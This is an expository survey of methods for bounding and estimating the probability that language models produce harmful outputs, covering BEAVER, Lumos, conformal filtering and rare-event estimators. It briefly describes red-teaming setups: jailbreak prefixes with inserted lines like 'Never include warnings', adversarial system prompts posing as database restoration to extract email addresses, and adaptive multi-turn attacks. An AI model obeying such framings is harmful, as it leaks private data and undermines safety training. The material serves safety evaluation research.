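*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to bound the probability $p$ that a model's answer to a given prompt is harmful. The first is to sample complete answers, count the harmful ones and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains $p$ with a chosen level of confidence. The second is to expand part of the tree of possible answers and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful texts found there. This sum is a lower bound on $p$ however the search is done. A heuristic score based on the network's internal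 activations guides the search, and if the score is poor, the search may find few harmful texts and the bound may be far below $p$.

They tested both methods on four questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. For phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, this allowed only about a dozen sampled answers. None was harmful, so the 95% interval for $p$ ran from 0 to 0.264 at temperature 1. The tree search proved that $p$ is at least $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the upper limit from sampling. Across all four questions at temperature 1, the proven lower bounds were at most about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, and the upper limits from sampling were between 5% and 28%.

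A lower bound also depends on how much of the harmful text the search finds. On one question, the bound for a 3-billion-parameter model was $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ at temperature 0.4 and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at 0.6. The search may have found less of the harmful text at 0.6, so the smaller bound doesn't show that the higher temperature is safer.

In three of the four tests, the oracle only checked for certain words. One answer it counted as harmful begins by warning that the activity is illegal and then mentions a common software package. A sound bound with such an oracle bounds the probability that those words appear, and showing that they amount to harm requires a separate argument.

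A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a model is unsafe, but proving that it is safe requires an upper bound. Suppose harm must have a probability of at most 0.001. To show that a model violates this requirement, a search has to find harmful texts with a total probability just above 0.001. If it finds less, the unexplored texts could still contain enough harm to violate it. To prove that the model meets the requirement, the search has to find acceptable texts with a total probability of at least 0.999. In BEAVER's code-completion tests, the tokens dropped to save memory had a total probability of 0.024 on average, 24 times what such a proof could leave out.

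For this reason, Suresh and colleagues use a much looser limit. They call a prompt safe if BEAVER's lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is at least 0.9, and risky if the upper bound is below 0.9. If 0.9 lies between the two bounds, the prompt is left unclassified. A safe prompt can still produce a bad answer up to one time in ten.

### Tree search compared with sampling

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampler that draws complete answers. The sampler adds the exact probability of each new acceptable answer to the lower bound and subtracts that of each new unacceptable answer from the upper bound. These bounds are also sound, but repeated answers don't tighten them, and each draw takes one forward pass per token even if it starts the same way as an earlier draw. Suresh and colleagues also ran their own version of the tree search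 by Nazeri and colleagues, whose results are given here as upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer. The table shows average bounds and, in brackets, average forward passes for the first 50 prompts of each task. In the toxicity task, a classifier judges continuations of provocative sentences.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Sampling | Method of Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
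| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.48–0.69 (1,007) | 0.37–0.86 (1,710) | 0–0.84 (1,240) |
| Code, Gemma-3-12B | 0.48–0.71 (960) | 0.36–0.89 (1,701) | 0–0.81 (1,081) |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 0.64–0.92 (742) | 0.58–0.99 (2,401) | 0–0.93 (1,340) |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 0.04–0.30 (544) | 0.03–0.96 (2,147) | 0–0.66 (758) |

BEAVER and the sampler could use up to 2,500 passes per prompt. The method of Nazeri and colleagues was allowed as many passes as BEAVER had used on the same prompt, but exceeded this limit because a single expansion can run the network on several extensions. BEAVER's intervals were 1.5 to 3.6 times narrower than the sampler's, with fewer passes. The comparison slightly favours BEAVER because the sampler stopped as soon as it could classify a prompt as safe or risky. On the toxicity prompts for Gemma, however, the sampler left 42 of 50 prompts unclassified, so early stopping explains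 little of the difference there. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke violations, and violations were often likely, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for very rare ones.

When a few texts hold most of the probability, the methods differ mainly in how many passes they need. In a third task, the model had to supply an email address in at most 16 tokens. BEAVER used 15 to 26 passes per prompt and left an average gap of at most 0.043. The sampler gave nearly the same verdicts with about 250 passes.

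Someone who accepts a statistical guarantee can get a tighter bound from the same number of forward passes. With 2,500 passes, a developer can draw 78 answers of 32 tokens. If none is bad, the zero-failure bound limits the probability of a bad answer to 3.8% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's average lower bound for Qwen3-4B on toxicity allows a probability of up to 36%. However, BEAVER's bounds are certain, and it can prove a rare violation from a single text that sampling would probably miss.

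BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on average while checking 32 prompts at once. For toxicity, running the classifier on every prefix took most of the time, so a slow oracle can take longer than the language model.

### Reach of the four methods

| Method | Access needed | Longest text tested | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMCHECKER | Next-token probabilities | 10 tokens | 7 billion parameters | Sound lower bound on reaching an event, for unrestricted sampling |
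| Spieker and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | 20 tokens | 87 million | Sound lower and upper bounds |
| BEAVER | Next-token probabilities | 32 tokens | 70 billion | Sound lower and upper bounds |
| Nazeri and colleagues, tree search | Next-token probabilities and internal activations | 128 tokens | 14 billion | Sound lower bound on harm |
| Nazeri and colleagues, sampling | Finished answers only | 128 tokens | 14 billion | Statistical lower and upper bounds |

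The length and variety of the answers are a bigger obstacle than model size, because a larger model slows each forward pass but does not make the tree bigger. The search by Nazeri and colleagues can handle 128 tokens because a lower bound does not require covering most of the tree. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches 32 tokens as finished, so its bounds do not cover violations in later tokens.

Reasoning models are even harder to bound because they may write thousands of tokens before the answer. Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains of thought for each of ten prompts per task, held each chain fixed and bounded only the answer that follows. Each bound is sound for its chain, but any conclusion about the prompt is statistical because it relies on sampled chains. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a bound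 for one chain is weak evidence about the prompt.

Checking the draft code in a model's chain of thought does not replace checking its answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the detector, but 80 of them led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the line where the insecure code belongs, so the model had not necessarily changed its plan.

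A bound also applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" in their prompt with "athlete" or "champ" made a male-leaning text much more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

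## Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

A deployed language model receives many prompts, so a bound for one prompt covers only a tiny part of its behaviour. Whether the next answer is bad depends on both the prompt that arrives and the tokens the decoder then draws, and both are random.

### Two models that fail 2% of the time

Suppose model A gives a bad answer to any given prompt with probability 0.02, while model B always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A test that draws one answer to each of many random prompts cannot distinguish them, because each answer is bad with probability 0.02 in both cases. But a user who gets a bad answer from model A can ask again and will get a good one 98% of the time. Model B will fail on the same prompt every time, and anyone who finds such a prompt can exploit it.

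Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the decoder draws a bad answer to prompt $x$. The average of $r(x)$ is 0.02 for both models. A two-layer specification instead limits the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,r(x) > \tau\,\big] \le \beta.$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $\beta$ is the largest acceptable share. With $\tau = 0.1$, the share is zero for model A and 2% for model B.

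By Markov's inequality, the average of 2% only limits the share of prompts with $r(x) > 0.1$ to 20%. Drawing two answers to each prompt gives more information. Both answers are bad (a double failure) with probability $r(x)^2$, which is above 0.01 when $r(x) > 0.1$, so the share of such prompts is at most 100 times the rate of double failures. For model A that rate is 0.0004, which lowers the limit to 4%. In a test with 5,000 prompts, model A would produce about two double failures and model B about 100.

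### Certification by sampled prompts

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, describe a procedure that several certifiers for language models share:

1. Write a program that generates a random prompt. This program defines $D$.
2. Run the program $n$ times independently.
3. Send each prompt to the model and let an oracle accept or reject the answer.
4. Compute an interval from the number of accepted answers, usually by the Clopper-Pearson method.

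Two earlier certifiers from the same group began this line of work. One, from 2024, tests for bias. It sends the model two prompts that differ only in a detail such as an engineer's gender, and a classifier checks whether the two answers treat the person alike. Both prompts start with the same random prefix, which the certifier builds from a known jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training. The certifier inserts extra instructions such as "Never include warnings" between the jailbreak's sentences, each with a fixed probability and in random order.

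The other certifier tests knowledge comprehension. Its program picks connected facts from a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. In the medical version, it might pick a drug, a disease it treats and another that makes the drug dangerous. It then writes a multiple-choice question about them, along with a long text containing the relevant information. Since the graph supplies the correct answer, a simple text comparison can check the model's answer. The medical graph has over 100,000 nodes and 4 million relations, so nobody could test every question.

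These certifiers draw one answer to each prompt. Their intervals therefore bound the average failure rate and cannot distinguish model A from model B.

### Lumos

The earlier certifiers were separate scripts, and a small change to the requirement could mean rewriting much of the code. Lumos is a programming language for specifying these requirements. A Lumos program begins with the confidence level, number of samples and interval type. The rest describes how to produce one sample: which parts of a graph to pick at random, how to turn them into a prompt, and which judge to apply.

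One program tests whole conversations using a graph that links similar harmful questions. It follows a random path through three different questions and asks them in a single conversation, which passes only if all three answers are safe. An adaptive version moves to a question further from the attacker's goal after a refusal and closer to it after a compliant answer. The turns of a conversation then depend on each other, but the interval is still valid because it only requires the conversations to be independent.

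To keep the samples independent, Chaudhary and colleagues also require that the judge keep no memory between samples and behave the same way throughout the test. A language model acting as judge therefore needs a new session for every sample. The model under test must meet the same conditions, so the interval would be invalid if the provider updated that model halfway through.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

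| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

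Both models used greedy decoding, so $r(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for each image, and the intervals bound the share of scenes that a model gets right. Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's sharp drop in accuracy on right turns in rain a critical safety risk. But a right turn is always possible in this test, so these errors are overcautious. Llava's errors about stopping are more dangerous. In one scene its answer was that the road was clear when a barrier stood directly ahead, and in clear weather its accuracy on this question was below 50%.

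The stated sample size of 200 per test does not fit all the figures, though this hardly affects the conclusions. Qwen2-VL's reported accuracy of 83.2% on right turns in clear weather is impossible with 200 samples but equals 208 out of 250, and several intervals are as narrow as expected from 250 samples.

In another experiment, a Lumos program ran BEAVER, the tree search described earlier, on random jailbreak prompts that asked for private email addresses. Clopper-Pearson does not apply here because BEAVER returns a lower and an upper bound for each prompt instead of a yes or no. The program averaged each bound over 50 prompts and added a margin for sampling error from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which works for any values between 0 and 1 and gives a smaller margin when they vary little. Averaged over ten such tests, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of revealing an address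 were 24% and 48% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 10% and 61% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

Chaudhary and colleagues report the 24% average with 95% confidence, but that confidence applies to each of the ten intervals separately. The average could be wrong if any interval is wrong, and the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten are correct.

When they instead drew one answer per prompt, the interval for the probability of a leak was 1% to 6% for both models. They attribute the difference to the decoder, since they sampled these answers with each model's default settings. With the same decoder and oracle, the two methods would estimate the same number, because the chance of a leak for a random prompt is the average of $r(x)$. If their explanation is right, a developer who tests with the default settings could greatly underestimate the risk for someone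 who runs the model with different settings.

### Sound bounds on sampled prompts

Suresh and colleagues used BEAVER to check the two-layer specification itself. Their limit of 0.9 for risky prompts corresponds to $\tau = 0.1$. They drew 300 random prompts for each of three tasks, counted those that BEAVER proved risky, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the distribution.

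Each prompt combines an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt (a system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the user's message). In the privacy task, the request lists five people with their email addresses and asks for a sixth person's address. The system prompt might tell the model that it is restoring a damaged database, with random additions such as an order not to shorten addresses. The answer counts as a leak if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the energy company Enron's emails. The next table gives the lower end of the 95% interval for the share of risky prompts.

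| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

For each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are therefore risky, with 95% confidence per model. A joint claim about all five requires the wider 99% intervals, whose smallest lower bound is 40.8%. By the union bound, the share of risky prompts exceeds 40.8% for all five models with at least 95% confidence.

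In the privacy results, Qwen3-4B is much closer to model B than to model A. BEAVER proved 153 prompts risky and 147 safe, and the average probability of an acceptable answer was at most 0.517. Since each safe prompt has a probability of at least 0.9, the risky prompts can average at most about 0.15, which means they leak an address at least about 85% of the time on average. An attacker therefore gains more by changing the system prompt than by repeating the request.

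Suresh and colleagues count prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided as not risky. When there are such prompts, the lower end of the interval still holds, but the upper end does not bound the true share of risky prompts. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 54 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B, proved 142 safe and left 104 undecided. The published interval is 13.8% to 22.8%, but counting all undecided prompts as risky raises the upper end to 58%. On privacy, BEAVER decided every prompt for this model, so both ends of the interval, 45.2% to 56.8%, bound the true share.

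Suresh and colleagues use three prompt distributions that are small enough to list in full, although they justify sampling by noting that prompt distributions are typically too large for this. The privacy distribution contains 10,000 prompts, and at the reported average of 0.4 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could check all of them in a little over an hour. The other two distributions, with 4,096 and 5,000 prompts, would each take less than six hours. Checking every prompt would replace the statistical guarantee with a sound bound on the share. Sampling becomes necessary when the program can generate many more prompts, or when each check takes longer.

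The 10,000 privacy prompts also contain only 50 different requests, each paired with 200 system prompts. The interval is valid for this collection but too narrow for new requests of the same kind. In the extreme case where all prompts with the same request behave alike, the 300 samples would count as only 50 observations. If half of those were risky, the 95% interval would run from 36% to 64%.

### Drawing answers until one is acceptable

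Certification measures how often a model fails, whereas conformal methods change its output to reach a chosen success rate. These methods use calibration prompts whose answers somebody has already judged. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) returns a set of answers instead of a single one. It draws answers one at a time and adds each to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already there. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after a fixed number of draws.

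One task is writing reports on X-rays, where a report is acceptable if its findings match a radiologist's. In one example, the first two reports mention problems that the patient does not have, and the third is correct. The set succeeds because it contains the third.

The rule has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence. The program chooses them during calibration so that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the set for a new prompt contains an acceptable answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It tests many combinations of thresholds and rejects any whose failure rate might exceed $\varepsilon$. With 500 calibration prompts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, a single combination passes at 95% confidence if at most 38 of its sets lack an acceptable answer. If the program tests 20 combinations and applies the union bound, the limit for each falls to 31. If no combination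 passes, the method gives no guarantee.

More draws help only on prompts where the model sometimes gives an acceptable answer. If each draw is acceptable with probability 0.3 on every prompt, seven draws include an acceptable answer 92% of the time. But if the model never gives an acceptable answer to 8% of prompts, no number of draws will raise the success rate to 95%. The user also has to find the acceptable answer in the set. To make this easier, Quach and colleagues mark individual phrases that are likely to be correct and provide a separate guarantee for them.

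### Removing claims until the rest is correct

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer with fewer claims than the original. GPT-4 splits its own answer into separate claims, and the method scores each one. The best-performing scoring rule counts how many of five alternative answers contain the same claim. The method removes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

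Suppose a biography of Abraham Lincoln contains four claims with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 1, and the third, that he was born in Idaho, is false. Removing it requires a threshold above 3, which also removes the fourth claim, even if that one is true. Calibration uses a set of answers whose claims people have checked. It finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from each answer, then applies the conformal ranking rule to these thresholds. With 50 answers and a target of 80%, it takes the 41st-smallest threshold. A new answer filtered at that threshold contains no false claim with probability at least 0.8.

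Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's claims by hand for 50 inputs from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the program removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the program removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, where each step counts as a claim, the program achieved a similar gain by removing only about 10% of the claims.

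An answer can meet this guarantee and still be less useful than the original. In one example, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes and noted that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only a blues guitarist of that name. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee has to be reported along with how much text remains.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation came from the small test halves. But even with all 50 answers used for calibration, one calibration set in twenty would give a true success rate below about 71%.

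Newer methods intervene while the model is generating text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates a family of output distributions and samples answers from an adjusted distribution, so they need no filtering afterwards. The paper also describes work from 2025 and 2026 that calibrates decisions within a longer process, such as when to stop a model's reasoning or reject an agent's sequence of actions.

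### Whose prompts does the guarantee cover?

Nobody knows the true distribution of future prompts, and the distributions in these tests are artificial. Few users write jailbreaks, so the privacy result does not mean that 42% of real conversations with these models are likely to leak an address. Conformal methods also depend on the distribution of the calibration prompts, and weighted versions can correct for a shift in that distribution only if the form of the shift is known.

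The certifiers reply that the distribution is part of the specification and that anyone can change it. In Lumos, a developer can give some scenarios more weight without rewriting the rest of the program. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a model's documentation could list a certified share of risky prompts for each oracle and distribution. A company that wants to use the model could then repeat the calculation with the prompts it expects, sampling them from its own records if it already runs a similar service.

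This reply is more convincing for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. Each of the 153 risky prompts for Qwen3-4B has a proven failure probability above 10%, whatever distribution it came from. But a guarantee that at most 1% of prompts are risky depends entirely on the distribution, because an attacker can choose every prompt from that 1%.

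## Estimating very rare outputs

Suppose a language model produces a certain bad output once in a million calls on average. A test of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of showing it. In a million independent calls, the probability that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

An output with a probability of one in a million appears once per million calls on average, but some batches of a million calls contain it several times and 37% don't contain it at all. At a billion calls a day, it appears about 1,000 times a day. Plain sampling needs about 3 million runs without the output to support an upper limit of one in a million on its probability, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with less computation.

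In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short test can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

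### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution $Q$ that makes the failure common, then corrects for having done so. Let $P$ be the real distribution and $F$ the set of failures. Then

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \in F] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in F]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \in F]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$, which is small if $Q$ draws $x$ much more often than $P$ does. The random quantity $x$ can be a prompt or an answer.

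Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a certain rare word, and the model fails on half of those prompts and no others. The failure probability is then 5 in a million. A tester draws 1,000 prompts from a distribution $Q$ that includes the word half the time and is otherwise unchanged. Each prompt with the word has weight $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$. About 250 prompts fail, so the estimate is about $250 \times 0.00002/1000$, or 5 in a million, with a relative standard error of about 5%. Plain sampling would need about 67 million prompts for the same accuracy.

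Suppose the model also fails on every prompt that contains a second word, which is unknown to the tester and occurs in one prompt in 10,000. The true failure probability is then 105 in a million. In 95% of tests, none of the 1,000 prompts contains the second word without the first, so the estimate is still 5 in a million with an apparent error of 5%, although it is 21 times too low. In most of the other tests, exactly one prompt contains the second word without the first. That prompt has weight 2 and raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million, which is 19 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many tests is correct, but a typical test gives an estimate that is far too low and has a small apparent error.

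Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's random answers to one prompt. Their $Q$ is a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They keep it close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, which also ensures that $Q$ can produce every text the original can. Otherwise, some failures might never appear, however many samples the tester draws.

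Their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so it checked only probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 and above. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. The estimate for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings of that request was 0.0015. The $5 \times 10^{-12}$ estimate may be right, but a $Q$ that misses the main route to a harmful answer would also produce a tiny number.

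The method gives only an estimate, and it needs the model's weights and a judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 0.001 even if the true rate is one in a million, and reweighting does not remove this error.

### Reading a probability off a fitted tail

A model chooses the token with the highest score, so a token's score minus the highest competing score measures how close the model came to choosing that token. Extrapolation records this gap for ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to it and estimates the probability that the gap is positive, even if none of the recorded gaps were.

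Suppose the gap has mean −5 and standard deviation 1. If it is Gaussian, it is positive with probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled and shifted to have the same mean and standard deviation, has heavier tails and gives a probability of 0.00066, about 2,300 times as high. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are no data.

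A more elaborate version splits the network's last internal vector into two parts and recombines them. If the output requires part $a$ and part $b$ each to take a value that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, 10,000 inputs will give about ten suitable values of each. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 100 million combinations, about 100 of which produce the output, so the estimate is one in a million. This is correct if the parts are independent, but the true probability is one in 1,000 if the same inputs produce both values, and zero if no input produces both. Extrapolation therefore also gives only estimates.

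### Splitting

Splitting writes a rare event as a chain of more common ones. Let $s(x)$ be a score that reaches $\tau$ when the failure occurs, and choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, with $L_0 = -\infty$. Then

$$\Pr[s(x) \ge \tau] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

With six levels and a conditional probability of 0.1 at each, the product is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The program starts with 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above that level. Then it does the same at the next level. In the ideal case, where the copies become independent of each other, the final estimate has a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to be as accurate.

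Splitting can miss a region too, so its result is also an estimate. Suppose one input in 100,000 belongs to an unusual type that always fails. The 1,000 starting inputs include this type only 1% of the time. If small changes to other inputs never lead to it, the program will usually report a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

### Four estimators on small transformers

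*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the first systematic comparison of such methods for language models. Wu and Hilton use random inputs and greedy decoding, so they estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words and Spanish text. They drew each input token independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find reference probabilities, and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

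Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS (independent token gradient importance sampling) uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more likely at each position separately. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score. This lets it find combinations of tokens as well. The other two methods extrapolate: GLD (Gaussian logit difference) fits a Gaussian curve to the score gap, and QLD (quadratic logit decomposition) recombines parts of the last internal vector as described above.

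For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the comparison used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions. The first row uses the best single number for all tokens in a distribution, which is roughly what plain sampling can achieve here.

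| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about ten times too high or nearly four times too low. The results also varied between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that pair letters with words, and 2.19 on Spanish text. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the method's assumption of independence.

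The losses make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which someone who needs an estimate in practice does not have.

### Scoring the estimates without repairs

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that accepts an estimate of zero:

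$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

This loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, underestimates get the larger penalty, and without $\varepsilon$ the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. When averaging over tokens, Parulekar and Liu weight the losses so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare tokens.

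They also built a splitting method, GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting). Small random changes are hard to make to text because it consists of separate tokens, so GA-AMLS changes the network's internal vectors instead. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 recorded vectors, starts with 2,000 of them and keeps about 40% at each level. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. The next table shows average losses on the same models and distributions, for one, two and four layers.

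| Method | Symmetric loss ($\alpha = 1.5$) | Loss that punishes underestimates ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

The two importance-sampling methods did best in the earlier comparison but come last in the new one. They often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so returned estimates of zero, which the new comparison does not correct. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

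QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and it takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. A tester who is mainly worried about missing a danger might therefore prefer QLD, but its estimates are not upper bounds. At $\alpha = 2$, even an estimate of 1 for a one-in-a-billion event gives a loss of less than 20, so QLD's average loss of 2,017 must include some severe underestimates.

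GA-AMLS estimates depend on the assumed shape of the tail. In a check on 12 hexadecimal targets, 8% of estimates with the default heavy tail were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% with a Gaussian tail. Splitting can also reach internal vectors that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical and not as a certification of safety.

The reference probabilities also contain errors. A token with probability one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets that appeared least often, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD on the symmetric loss.

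### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer with a small test may want to know how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the failure probabilities $r(x)$ of the tested prompts. Let $r_n$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\ln r_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

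and fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values of $r(x)$ in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.03%, so $-\ln r_n$ is 8, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1.8%, so $-\ln r_n$ is 4. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then halves $-\ln r_n$. The forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 13.5%, and one in 100,000 has a failure probability above 37%.

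The assumption comes from extreme value theory, in which the maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, then tested whether it fitted. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest $r(x)$ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts that asked Claude models for dangerous information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data.

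The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run of the model but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

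Small risks can also add up across many prompts, even if no single prompt is very likely to produce a bad answer. Forecasts based on 1,000 test prompts estimated the probability of at least one bad answer across all prompts, and they were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Every forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and no experiment went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this. Angell and colleagues found that their own estimates of $r(x)$ predicted the worst prompts in a held-out set well, but that set was only about twice as large as the test set. Both sets also came from rewordings of the same 309 requests, so nearly every request probably appeared in both.

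### From an estimate to a bound

An importance-sampling estimate $\hat p$ is never negative and equals $p$ on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20p$ with probability at most 5%. A tester who fixes $Q$ in advance can therefore claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least $\hat p/20$. For example, an estimate of one in 10,000 gives a lower bound of one in 200,000. For a single prompt, summing the exact probabilities of the distinct bad answers in the sample also gives a sound lower bound, as in the guided search by Nazeri and colleagues.

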